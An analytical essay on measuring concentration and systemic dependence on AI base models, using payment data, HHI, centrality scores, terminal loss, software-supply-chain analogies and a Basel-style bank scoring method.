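Company payments give a view of ordinary businesses that OpenRouter's data can't. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and invoices, publishes a monthly index of the American businesses that pay each AI provider. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 43.8% paid Anthropic in August 2026 and 39.8% paid OpenAI. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) notes that the index measures whether companies pay, not how much they spend or use. A clinic with one subscription therefore counts the same as a bank with a $2 million bill.

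Even when spending is known, it can change with prices while dependence stays the same. Ramp reports that the effective price per million tokens fell by 41% from its March 2026 peak, from $1.15 to $0.68. At those prices, a hospital that sent M the same work would have spent about two-fifths less. Checking tokens or requests can help show whether a fall in spending on a model reflects lower prices or less reliance on it.

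Payment records also miss firms that run downloaded weights themselves, as Airbnb does, and a firm that buys Claude through Bedrock may appear only as Amazon's customer. Ramp estimates that 6.4% of businesses that spend on AI use open-source models, by counting customers of routing platforms such as OpenRouter. Ramp thinks the true figure is probably lower, because those platforms also sell closed models. But the count leaves out companies that run open models themselves, which biases the estimate downward.

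Surveys of total AI spending are less useful for weighting dependencies. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that American firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. Those averages show how fast firms are investing, but they don't measure how much a particular hospital depends on a particular model.

### The share of critical tasks

To calculate this share, a firm lists the tasks whose failure would do serious harm and counts those that need the model, directly or through a vendor. If the hospital has 20 critical tasks and three rely on M, M's share is 15%. This is the best of the five weights for questions about harm because it would rank the payment approver above the email sorter.

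It is also the most expensive to collect and the easiest to manipulate. Someone who knows the work has to decide which tasks are critical, and the answer depends on how finely they divide them. The hospital could list "medication safety" as one task or as five, and M's share would change even if the hospital used M in the same way. Two hospitals' figures are therefore comparable only if both use the same list of tasks. A firm that expects extra supervision may prefer a short list. The Financial Stability Board warns that surveys alone may not be enough to judge criticality, which requires a deep understanding of how AI fits into each firm's operations.

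The best-known official figures on AI suppliers in finance count use cases without weighting them by importance. They come from a survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which covered 118 firms in 2024, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* reports that third parties supplied a third of AI use cases, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common model providers made up 44% of all model providers that firms named, up from 18%.

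The 44% is a share of mentions, so supplying one firm's fraud detection counts the same as supplying another firm's meeting summaries. The survey also covers older kinds of machine learning. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that foundation models (also called base models) made up only 17% of use cases. The 44% therefore can't be used to estimate how concentrated British finance is on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

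Both surveys are now out of date. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) says the next edition was due in 2026. Its results will be a better starting point than the 2024 figures. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) is newer, but it is a global survey, so it can't extend the British trend.

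### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Once every link has a weight, the shares can go into a measure of concentration. The usual choice is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A single supplier with a 100% share scores 10,000, and four equal suppliers score 2,500. Squaring the shares gives large ones much more influence than small ones. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same concentration.

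Suppose eight vendors sell discharge software, each with 12.5% of the hospitals. The score by vendor is 8 × 12.5², or 1,250, which suggests a competitive market. But if six of the vendors run on M and the other two each use a different model, M's share is 75%. The score by base model is then 75² + 12.5² + 12.5², or about 5,938, which is equivalent to 1.7 equal suppliers. If the last two vendors shared a model, the score would be 6,250.

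When some vendors don't disclose which model they use, the score can only be given as a range, as can a model's share of use. Suppose only four of the six vendors confirm that they use M. The score is then 3,125 if the other two each have a model of their own and 5,938 if both use M.

Any fault in the weights also carries over to the index. For the hospital's two small models, P and Q, the index is about 9,870 when weighted by tokens and 5,200 when weighted by spending. Neither figure reflects the fact that Q handles the only critical task.

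Demirer and colleagues calculated the index separately for different types of use on OpenRouter in 2025. Translation scored close to 8,000, about the same as a market in which one supplier has 89% and another has 11%. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. The score for all uses together was considerably lower, because different models led in different fields. Hospitals could therefore depend heavily on one model even if the score for the whole AI market were low, so the index needs to be calculated separately for each use that matters. These scores describe OpenRouter's customers, and Demirer and colleagues caution that its market shares do not represent the global market.

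### Using several models

Multi-homing means using several models in the same period. It can reduce dependence on one model, but only if the others do real work or could take over that model's work.

Demirer and colleagues studied company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. At most of those firms, one model still accounted for over 90% of usage, which the researchers read as a sign of experimentation. A substantial minority used a second model for at least 15% of their work. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so many firms' second model probably came from the same developer as the first and ran on the same cloud.

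An earlier analysis, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used more than one model (multi-homing). This is weaker evidence about apps elsewhere, because easy switching between models is one of the main reasons to use OpenRouter.

Payment data show multi-homing between AI companies. Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that 16% of businesses on Ramp paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier. Kharazian offers two explanations: different teams may prefer different tools, or businesses may be trying a second vendor before they settle on one. In either case, a firm wouldn't necessarily have a backup. If the hospital uses M for all its discharge letters and another model, N, for all its billing, it has two suppliers overall but only one for each task.

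When a source publishes only each provider's share, arithmetic can still give a minimum overlap. The Decoder reports that 34.4% of companies on Ramp paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3% paid OpenAI. These add up to 66.7%, but VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) puts the share of businesses that paid for any AI at just over 50%, so at least about 16% must have paid both.

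A contract, an invoice or a working login does not prove that a second supplier is ready. The firm's own records can usually settle the question:

| Record | Live second supplier | Dormant contract |
|---|---|---|
| Request log | Real work on the same task every week | Nothing since the trial |
| Bill | Rises and falls with use | Zero, or the same minimum fee every month |
| Usage limit | High enough for the whole workload | Still set for a trial |
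| Log from the last outage | Traffic rose when the main supplier failed | No change |

The last row is the most informative, because it shows what happened when the firm needed the backup. A firm with no recent outage would need to test switching deliberately. Even a supplier that passes every row may run on M, so the mapper should also check the supplier's base model and host.

For a quick estimate, the mapper can take the largest supplier's share of each critical task's traffic, ignoring any supplier with no traffic in the past month. If one supplier handles 95% of the traffic, the task has one main supplier, even if others are under contract. The remaining 5% is still useful because it shows that the second connection works and that staff know how to use it.

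### What only providers can see

The most useful records belong to the companies that run the models. A provider's logs show how many requests each customer sends, to which version and at what time of day. They also show how much of the provider's traffic comes from a few large resellers, and which customers stopped sending requests during an outage and resumed afterwards. Demirer and colleagues had Azure's usage records for their study, and two of the four researchers work at Microsoft.

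Each provider sees only its own part of the market. Anthropic can't tell from its logs whether a customer that sends fewer requests has moved to GPT or gone out of business. The API figures in its Economic Index cover only traffic sent directly to Anthropic, so they leave out firms that use Claude through Amazon or Google.

Providers also know little about what happens to an answer after they send it. OpenRouter sorts about 0.25% of prompts into subjects such as health or finance, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each. A "health" label could cover both a hospital's question about vitamins and its check for a dangerous drug combination, and only the hospital knows which of the two could injure a patient if the answer were wrong.

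A full set of weights therefore needs figures from several parties. Suppose M's provider reports that the note service sends M 40 million requests a month, and the note service reports that the invented hospital accounts for 2% of its notes. Around 800,000 of those requests come from the hospital's notes, and the hospital can say how many of its critical tasks depend on them. This estimate assumes every note takes the same number of requests. If the hospital's consultations run longer than average, its true figure is probably higher.

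## Computing a model's centrality

Once the links have weights, the mapper can calculate a centrality score for each model. Several scores are available, and they can rank the same two models differently. A small invented example shows why:

A → services 1 and 2

A → fine-tuned model → services 3, 4 and 5

A → agent platform → services 6 and 7

B → agent platform → services 6 and 7

B → services 8, 9 and 10

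A and B are base models, and the ten numbered services are the end services. A's provider hosts the fine-tuned model, so it stops when A stops. If the fine-tuned model's owner ran a copy elsewhere, a graph of outages should leave out its link to A.

### Direct dependents and reach

The simplest score is a count of arrows:

direct dependents of v = number of arrows that leave v

The number of direct dependents is the number of parties a provider would have to warn before retiring a model. Model A has four direct dependents (two services, the fine-tuned model and the platform), and model B also has four. The tie is misleading because two of A's direct dependents have dependents of their own, while only one of B's does.

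Reach counts everything further along:

reach of v = number of end services that v leads to along the arrows

To calculate reach, a program starts at A, follows every arrow and marks each point it arrives at, never following the arrows from the same point twice. A has a reach of 7 and B has a reach of 5. Services 6 and 7 count toward both.

### Betweenness

Betweenness shows which intermediaries lie on the routes between other points:

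betweenness of v = sum, over all pairs s and t, of (shortest paths from s to t through v) ÷ (all shortest paths from s to t)

Neither s nor t can be v. The agent platform scores 4 because it lies on the only routes from A and B to services 6 and 7. The fine-tuned model scores 3. A and B both score zero because nothing in the graph lies upstream of them. Ranking by betweenness therefore puts every base model at the bottom, tied with the end services. The score is still useful for finding a gateway or marketplace that many services rely on without their operators thinking about it.

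### PageRank and Katz centrality

PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, gives a point more credit when its dependents have many dependents themselves:

PageRank(v) = (1 − d) ÷ N + d × sum, over direct dependents u, of (PageRank(u) ÷ number of things u relies on)

N is the number of points, here 14, and d is usually 0.85. When the scores are scaled to add up to 100%, A gets 24.7% and B gets 16.9%. Standard software is designed for arrows that run the other way, from a page to the pages it cites. If the mapper forgets to reverse the arrows, services 6 and 7 rank first and the two base models rank last.

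Katz centrality is similar but does not divide a dependent's score among the things it relies on:

Katz(v) = 1 + a × sum, over direct dependents u, of Katz(u)

The number a sets how much less a distant dependent counts than a near one. With a = 0.5, A scores 4.25 and B scores 3.5.

The two formulas treat the agent platform differently, and neither accounts for how it would fail. PageRank credits A and B with half the platform each, which is too little if the platform needs both models and too much if it can run on either, since it would then keep working after losing one. Katz credits each model with the whole platform, which is right only if the platform needs both.

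Both scores also respond to how developers package their work. A critique of software rankings, *the mismeasure of open source* (2026), describes a Rust project that publishes forty packages where a Python project of the same size would publish one. The Rust project then appears as forty points, and the links among them inflate its PageRank. AI models have the same problem, since most of the direct children of IBM's Granite 3.1 are quantised copies. If someone posts ten quantised copies of the fine-tuned model in the example and no service uses them, A's PageRank rises from 1.5 to 3 times B's, while A's reach stays at 7.

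### Terminal loss

None of these scores takes account of fallbacks. Terminal loss does:

terminal loss of v = end services that stop without v ÷ all end services

The calculation needs a rule for when a service stops. Niu, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability*, give one that covers both strict and tolerant dependency. A point with d inputs, of which m are unavailable, fails when

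m ≥ max(1, ⌈τ × d⌉)

The brackets mean "round up", and τ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. At τ = 0, losing one input is enough to stop the point. At τ = 1, the point keeps running as long as one input survives. At τ = 0.5, a platform with two inputs fails if it loses one, because half of two is one, but a platform with three inputs survives the same loss. The platform in the example counts as able to run on either model only if τ is above 0.5.

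To find A's terminal loss, the mapper removes A and applies the rule to each remaining point, taking inputs before the points that rely on them. Services 1 to 5 always stop. If the platform needs both models, services 6 and 7 stop too, and the loss is 7/10. If the platform can run on B alone, the loss is 5/10. The corresponding losses for B are 5/10 and 3/10.

Strict terminal loss is reach expressed as a share, so it adds nothing to a map that already shows reach. The tolerant figure does add information, but it depends on facts that mappers often lack, such as whether the platform's second connection works. Niu and colleagues prove that, whatever the tolerance, the loss is at most the share of services that have some route through the failed link, and at least the share whose every route runs through it. The same reasoning applies to removing a whole model. A mapper who knows the links but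 not the fallbacks can therefore report that A's loss is between 5/10 and 7/10, and only a test of switching can narrow that range.

Suppose service 8 checks prescriptions and counts ten times as much as any other service. The weights now add up to 19. The tolerant losses become 5/19 for A and 12/19 for B, so the ranking reverses.

| Measure | A | B | Fine-tuned model | Agent platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
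| Direct dependents | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Reach | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| PageRank | 24.7% | 16.9% | 12.8% | 9.7% |
| Katz (a = 0.5) | 4.25 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Terminal loss, strict | 7/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Terminal loss, tolerant | 5/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Tolerant, service 8 counts ten times | 5/19 | 12/19 | 3/19 | 2/19 |

The weight of ten is a judgment, and someone will dispute it. It helps to work out the weight at which the ranking changes. B overtakes A once service 8 counts more than three times as much as each of the other services. People who can't agree on ten may still agree that a prescription checker matters more than three times as much as a tool for sorting email.

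Adding two models' tolerant losses also doesn't give the loss when both fail. Five services stop if only A fails and three if only B fails, but all ten stop if both fail together, because the platform's fallback has failed too.

### A worked case from Bioconductor

Niu and colleagues applied the rule to Bioconductor, a collection of software packages for analysing biological data. Their graph has 2,030 packages and 9,496 declared dependencies, and they chose 1,416 of the packages as the outcomes to protect. They cut single links rather than removing whole packages. Under strict dependency, cutting the link from the package GenomicAlignments to the package rtracklayer stops 442 packages, including 342 of the 1,416 protected ones, for a terminal loss of 24%.

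"Stops" here means only that nobody could install or rebuild the package at its present version, assuming nobody repairs or replaces the missing part. Copies already installed would keep working. The 24% is a calculated prediction. The paper suggests checking such predictions against packages that maintainers have withdrawn in the past, but does not do so.

The same link shows why counting paths can mislead. It lies on 221,031 paths from a root (a package that relies on nothing else in the graph) to an outcome, but these paths join only 1,368 pairs of root and outcome, involving only 342 outcomes. Niu and colleagues call the number of pairs a link's thickness. In the A and B example, the link from A to the platform and the link from the platform to service 6 each have a thickness of 2. Under strict dependency, cutting the first link stops two services, while cutting the second stops only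 service 6, which thickness counts once for each of the two models upstream of it.

To see how much this matters, the researchers ranked links by several scores, cut the top 5% one at a time, and compared the average loss with the largest average loss they could have achieved. In one family of synthetic networks, ranking by thickness achieved 36% of the maximum. Dividing thickness by the number of roots, which leaves only the count of outcomes, raised this to 72%. In a network of physics citations, the same correction raised it from 21% to 94%. In Bioconductor, thickness already achieved 98%, so there was little to gain.

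These results hold for strict dependency. On a map of the Rio Grande's tributaries, where the researchers assumed that any surviving input would do, counting downstream outcomes achieved only 10% of the maximum, while betweenness achieved 74%. When inputs can replace one another, the links that do damage if lost are the ones with no alternative route, and betweenness is better at finding those. The river results were also sensitive to the rule used. The average loss was 97% of its strict value at a tolerance of exactly one half, but less than 0.1% just above that.

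It would therefore be a mistake to choose one centrality score for an AI model before finding out whether its dependents have working fallbacks. Calculating terminal loss directly avoids the choice, and a laptop can do it quickly for a graph of a few thousand services.

One of the paper's tests compared scores with effects that biologists had measured by disturbing regulator genes in the bacterium *E. coli*. Choosing eight of the 77 regulators by thickness achieved 71% of the largest possible effect, compared with 58% for choosing at random. Across all 77, thickness had almost no correlation with effect size (0.04). Bacteria are very different from AI services, but the result is a reason to test a few predicted losses against real outages before relying on the rest.

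### Packages and maintainers on npm

Researchers have measured reach for software much longer than for models. The best-known study, *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019), examined npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. Its data end in April 2018 and cover 676,539 packages with about 4.5 million dependencies.

A package's reach is the set of all packages that rely on it, directly or through others. The five packages with the most reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 dependents, or 20% to 25% of the registry. Counting only direct dependencies misses most of this reliance, because the average package relied directly on only 2.8 others but through them on about 80.

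The reverse count, of everything a package relies on, provides a check on the data. Each dependency links one upstream package to one downstream package, so the average number of packages upstream must equal the average number downstream. Zimmermann and colleagues state this, but report averages of about 80 and about 230. The two figures probably come from different selections of packages or versions. Anyone mapping AI dependencies can quickly run the same check, and a mismatch means that something in the data needs explaining.

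The study also measures maintainer reach. A maintainer is someone who can publish new versions of a package, and their reach is the combined reach of all their packages, with each dependent counted once. In 2018, 391 maintainers each reached more than 10,000 packages, and twenty accounts together reached over half the registry. An attacker who steals one maintainer's password can change every package that maintainer publishes, so measuring each package separately understates the danger.

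The counterpart for AI is the provider. If one company owned both A and B, its reach would be all ten services. Adding the two models' figures would give twelve, because two services would be counted twice. Treating the models separately would hide that a single price rise or stolen credential could affect all ten.

The npm reach figures measure what an attack could affect, but they are a poor guide to which package an attacker will choose. In 2018 an attacker persuaded the owner of the event-stream package to hand over control. Event-stream had a reach of 5,466, and 1,165 other packages had at least as much.

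Reach on npm also counts packages rather than end services, so an abandoned experiment adds as much to it as a library used in a bank's website. Family trees of models on Hugging Face have the same weakness.

### The OpenSSF criticality score

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) took a different approach and combined many signals into one number. OpenSSF's *Criticality Score* runs from 0 for the least critical project to 1 for the most critical, and the foundation wants to use it to decide where security work should go first. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* gives the formula:

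score = (1 ÷ Σαᵢ) × Σ [αᵢ × log(1 + Sᵢ) ÷ log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))]

Sᵢ is the project's value on signal i, αᵢ is that signal's weight, and Tᵢ is the value at which a project earns full marks on that signal. Most of the ten signals describe activity, such as the number of contributors, releases and comments. Only one directly concerns dependents, and it counts how often commit messages (the notes programmers attach to code changes) mention the project.

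The Linux Foundation works through a sample project whose weighted signals add up to 7.998. It divides by 9.5 and reports a score of 0.841. But the weight for time since the last update is negative, so the ten weights actually add up to 8.5, and the correct score is 0.941. An error of that size could move a project a long way up or down a ranking, and nobody would notice it from the score alone.

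The logarithms create a bigger problem for measuring dependence. The sample project has 39,830 mentions, only 8% of the 500,000 needed for full marks, yet it gets 81% of the marks for that signal. Ten times as many mentions would raise its overall score by just 0.04. A base model's score could hardly change even if it went from supporting a few hospitals to supporting most of them.

In *Apples and apples*, Plate (2022) compared the score with a census of packages found inside real companies' applications. The 1,342 packages that Plate could score averaged 0.45, and the lowest scored 0.02. Few of these packages came from the 200 top-scoring projects in their programming language. Plate points out that the score counts only open-source dependents. This omission would be far worse for base models, since most commercial dependents are private.

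According to *the mismeasure of open source*, scores like this often record missing data as zero. One listing showed the file-transfer program curl with 10,000 downloads a year, when it has about 20 billion installations. The count was accurate but covered only the few channels that report downloads. A base model that companies run on their own servers could look just as unimportant.

Users can also change the weights, and pkg.go.dev's *Open Source Project Criticality Score (Beta)* explains how. Two published scores are therefore comparable only if the settings are given for both. OpenSSF publishes its formula, weights and thresholds, so anyone can find the arithmetic slip. Anyone who publishes a composite score for base models should do the same and report reach and terminal loss beside it.

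### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the flaws could, under certain conditions, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

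The flaws did not break much of the web, though their reach of 70% suggested they could. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) credits a plan that gave the largest hosting companies the fixes before the public, and adds that the flaws were hard to exploit. Some attackers still succeeded. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) dates the earliest attempts to 17 October, and The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an attack by a group with suspected links to China. Six weeks later, in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) was still asking whether the security industry had overreacted.

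PHP's reach was a good guide to how many organisations had to act, but not to how many came to harm. The same is probably true of a flaw in a base model, where the harm will depend on how easily someone can exploit the flaw and how fast the provider responds.

The case also shows why a dependency map is useful. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had arrived. A hospital that learned of a dangerous fault in M would face the same questions, and would be better off having answered them in advance.

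Most of the web uses PHP, yet its core security team is a small group of volunteers and contractors, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). Large model providers have far more staff. But similarly small teams may maintain the free software that connects those providers' models to customers, so a map of AI dependence should include that software.

A provider that hosts its own model can repair it once for every customer. PHP runs on many separate servers, and each operator has to install the fix, so Whittaker expected patching to continue for some time. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the developers had to fix seven more critical flaws in November, one of them left by an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. Open-weight models are closer to PHP than to hosted models, because every company that runs a copy must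 replace it.

### When a model gets worse without breaking

Several lessons from software apply directly to models. Indirect dependents outnumber direct ones, one owner can control many central points, and missing data can make a model look less important than it is. The idea of failure is harder to apply.

An AI model can get worse while every service that relies on it keeps running. By contrast, when a maintainer withdrew the small npm package left-pad in 2016, a large share of other packages became unavailable, and their developers found out at once. Software can also fail silently, and flaws in PHP caused such failures for over a decade. But a program that stays on a fixed version of a package will normally keep giving the same results. A customer of a hosted model can't assume this, since the provider may change how the service runs.

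Suppose A's provider cuts the computing behind each answer, for the fine-tuned model as well, and three more answers in every hundred come out wrong. No service stops, so A's terminal loss is zero. The platform's fallback doesn't help either, because the platform switches to B only when A stops responding. How much the services suffer depends on how much of their work A does:

exposure to v = sum, over end services, of (weight × share of the service's work that v does) ÷ sum of all weights

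If the platform sends 30% of its requests to A and 70% to B, and the ten services count equally, the exposure to A is (5 + 2 × 0.3) ÷ 10, or 56%. Assuming the services handle equal numbers of requests and pass on every error, about 1.7 more answers in every hundred will be wrong across all ten. The increase would be smaller if staff checked the answers.

A report on a model therefore needs at least two numbers, terminal loss for outages and exposure for falls in quality. DebtRank, which was designed to track how partial losses spread between banks, could in principle combine the two. Exposure is harder to calculate because it requires usage data for each link, but a model is probably more likely to get slightly worse in a given month than to disappear.

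### How much a partial map can show

Every available map of AI use is incomplete. To test what can be learned from a partial map, Niu and colleagues built 1,620 synthetic networks, each with 2,000 to 10,000 points and 100 roots. They drew a random sample of outcomes from each network and traced every input back to its origin, a method that also suits AI services.

On average, tracing 7.24% of outcomes was enough to find 90 of the 100 roots. Ranking links reliably by thickness required tracing 87.7% of outcomes. The researchers considered a ranking reliable if its correlation with the true ranking was at least 0.9 at that sample size and at every larger one they tried.

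The gap arises because tracing one service is enough to show that a root exists, but comparing two links requires knowing how many services depend on each. When the researchers sampled 20 of 100 outcomes in one set of networks, about 70% of the links they found led to only one sampled outcome, which makes those links nearly impossible to rank against one another.

A partial map can also look much more accurate than it is. In a real citation network, the researchers traced 25 of 50 recent papers back to their sources. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true one among the links they had found, but only 0.29 across all links. Someone who checked only the links already on the map would see only the higher figure.

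The 7.24% figure is probably too optimistic for AI. In the synthetic networks, every root led directly to at least one outcome, which makes roots easy to find. In Bioconductor, tracing 20% of outcomes found only 48 of the 91 roots. A sample of hospital software would soon find GPT, Claude and Gemini, but it could miss a specialist model that only a few clinics use to read eye scans.

The 87.7%, on the other hand, is too pessimistic for the most common question, how much depends on the biggest models, because it applies to ranking thousands of links, most of them minor. Estimating the reach of one large model is more like running an opinion poll. If 70% of all services rely on model A and 50% on model B, a random sample of 100 will usually put A between 61% and 79% and B between 40% and 60%, which is enough to tell them apart even if the sample is 1% of the market. But if a link supports only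 three in 10,000 services, the same sample has only about a 3% chance of including any of them.

A partial map of dependencies can support a statement such as "most hospital discharge services rely on A", but not a ranking of every gateway, plug-in and fine-tuned model in between. Since a minor link may lead to a critical service, it is best when time is limited to trace critical services completely and sample the rest.

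These estimates depend on two conditions that AI data seldom meet. The sample must be random, which rules out demonstrations that hobbyists chose to post, and each service must be traced all the way to the model it uses. If some vendors won't name their model, A's share can only be estimated as a range, and sampling more services of the same kind would not narrow it.

### Agents that call one another

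Calculating terminal loss requires processing each input before anything that depends on it. This is possible only if the graph has no loops, and agents that delegate work to one another easily create loops.

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) use a graph of agents to manage risk in banks. An arrow runs from each agent to any agent that uses its output or calls it as a tool. If an agent fails its safety tests, their system blocks everything downstream. In a simulation with 17 agents, when an agent that executes trades failed, the system blocked six others and left ten running. They prove that the blocked agents are exactly those downstream of the failure, but this follows from their blocking rule. The result shows which agents the bank would switch off as a precaution. Some of those might have kept working, since the rule blocks an agent even if it has a good fallback.

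Their method also requires a graph without loops, though they acknowledge that real systems often have them. In the A and B example, suppose service 8 is an agent that starts sending some tasks to the platform, while the platform sends others back, so that each relies on the other. A's reach rises from 7 to 8 because its influence now passes through the platform to service 8. A program can still calculate reach because it follows each point at most once, but loops cause more problems for the other measures.

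PageRank lowers A's score from 24.7% to 22.9%, even though more services now rely on A, because some of the credit circulates between the platform and service 8 instead of passing up to the models. Katz centrality can fail to give a finite score, because a loop creates infinitely many paths and their total is finite only if a is small enough. With three agents that all call one another, a has to be below 0.5, so the setting used earlier no longer works.

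A program can miscalculate terminal loss without any warning. Suppose each agent can carry on with any one of its inputs, and A and B both go down. A simple program starts with everything running and shuts down any point that has lost all its inputs. The platform and service 8 are inputs to each other, so the program leaves both running, along with services 6 and 7. It reports a loss of 7/10, but no model is available to anyone, so the true loss is 10/10.

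The remedy is to start with everything switched off except the working base models, then switch on each point that has enough support. With A and B down, nothing comes on. But this fails under strict dependency, where the platform and service 8 each need the other to be running first, so neither starts even when both models are working. For strict loops, merging the looping agents into a single point that fails if any outside input fails works better. Niu and colleagues applied this step to their citation data but found no loops to merge.

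Narayanan and Nagaraj instead unroll the loop. They make a separate copy of each agent for every round, up to a maximum number of rounds, so the platform in round 1 feeds service 8 in round 2. The graph then has no loops, but five agents with a limit of 20 rounds become 100 points. If copies are counted as dependents, raising the limit could make a model look 20 times as important, so reach should count each service once. The software that runs the agents also has to enforce the limit, or real conversations will run for more rounds than the graph includes.

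Unrolling preserves the order of events, which merging loses. A mistake that enters in round 1 has many rounds to spread, while one that enters in round 19 has almost none.

The arrows between agents are also less stable than those between a product and its model. An agent chooses which tools and other agents to call while it works, and may choose differently the next time it gets the same request. A graph drawn from configuration files shows the calls an agent may make, so it will usually overstate reach. A graph drawn from a month of logs shows only the calls the agent did make, so it can miss a rare call that matters only in an emergency, such as a call to a fallback.

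## Scoring systemic importance as bank regulators do

Each centrality score describes only one aspect of a model's position. Bank regulators faced a similar problem after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. They wanted banks whose failure would harm the whole financial system to hold extra capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, but no single figure identified those banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision therefore combines 13 figures into one score of systemic importance, meaning how much a bank's failure would harm that system.

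### How the Committee scores a bank

Every year supervisors collect the 13 figures from the world's 75 largest banks, any other bank on the previous year's list, and banks that national supervisors add. The figures fall into five categories: size, interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity and cross-border activity.

For each figure, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for all banks in the sample. It multiplies this share by 10,000 to express it in basis points, so a bank with 3% of the total gets 300. It then averages the figures within each category, giving two of the four substitutability figures half the weight of the others. The final score is the plain average of the five categories:

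score = (size + interconnectedness + substitutability + complexity + cross-border activity) ÷ 5

Despite the name, a high substitutability score means that a bank is hard to replace. The Committee measures it by the bank's share of services such as processing payments and holding clients' assets, because customers have more trouble replacing a supplier with a large share. In 2013 the Committee found that this category was raising the scores of dominant banks more than intended, so it capped the category at 500. Without the cap, JPMorgan and Citi would have had to hold more capital, according to *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges*.

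A score of 130 or more makes a bank globally systemically important. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, publishes the score ranges, called buckets. Bucket 1 runs from 130 to 229 and requires extra capital worth 1% of the bank's risk-adjusted assets. Each further bucket covers another 100 points, and the requirement rises to 3.5% in bucket 5. The Committee created an empty bucket at the top to discourage the largest banks from becoming even more important. That bucket was still empty in November 2026, and JPMorgan was alone in bucket 4, according to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经.

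Supervisors can also use judgment to move a bank to a different bucket or add one that scored below 130. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision expects this to be rare and requires documented evidence. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case for a lower capital requirement than for a higher one, and the reverse is true for foreign supervisors. A similar rule would be useful for AI, since a country that is home to a large model provider may be tempted to argue for a lower score.

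### A score for a base model

To apply the method to AI, a mapper needs a measurable quantity for each category. The table gives one possible set of quantities, with invented shares for the base model M.

| Category | What the Committee measures in a bank | Possible measure for a base model | M's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | Requests, tokens or spending | 30% |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities issued | Links to intermediaries, such as agent platforms and gateways | 40% |
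| Substitutability | Payments, clients' assets, underwriting and trading | Critical tasks with no working fallback | 10% |
| Complexity | Private derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale | Hours needed to rebuild and retest customised services | 20% |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country | Use outside the provider's home country | 50% |

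Every entry has to be a share of a total across all the models in the sample, so the effort of moving off a model has to be measured in hours of work rather than elapsed time, such as six weeks. If replacing every model would take 100,000 hours and M's customers account for 20,000 of them, M's share is 20%.

M's five shares average 30%, so its score is 3,000 basis points. The Committee's cap would lower its substitutability score from 1,000 to 500 and its total score to 2,900.

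The cap would be a bad idea for AI. Suppose another model, N, has shares of 10%, 10%, 90%, 20% and 20%. N supports 90% of the critical tasks that have no fallback, while M supports 10%, but without the cap both score 3,000. The cap would cut N's score to 1,300, less than half of M's, even though N is far harder to replace. Anyone who publishes such a score should publish the five shares too.

Shares can also understate a model's reach. In the earlier example, seven of the ten services relied on model A and five on model B, including two that relied on both. The Committee's arithmetic gives A 7/12 of the total, or 58%, although 70% of the services rely on it. The difference grows as more services use several models.

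Judgment would matter more for AI than for banks. A specialist model that directs a country's ambulances might account for less than 0.1% of total use and score close to zero in four of the five categories. A supervisor who knew what the model did could add it to the list, but only if the dependency map included it.

### Why the bank cutoff does not transfer

Ignoring the cap, the scores in a sample of 75 banks add up to 10,000, so the average is about 133. That is almost the same as the cutoff of 130, so a bank needs only a roughly average score among the world's largest banks to make the list.

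In a market with five base models, the average score is 2,000. A model with only 1.5% of every category would score 150 and still count as systemically important. M's score of 3,000 would put it in bucket 29.

Moving the cutoff to the new average doesn't solve the problem. A model with 19% of every category would score 1,900 and would not be designated, yet its failure could affect almost a fifth of all critical tasks that have no fallback. If one competitor left the market, the average, and with it the cutoff, would rise to 2,500, so a model could gain customers and still stay below the cutoff.

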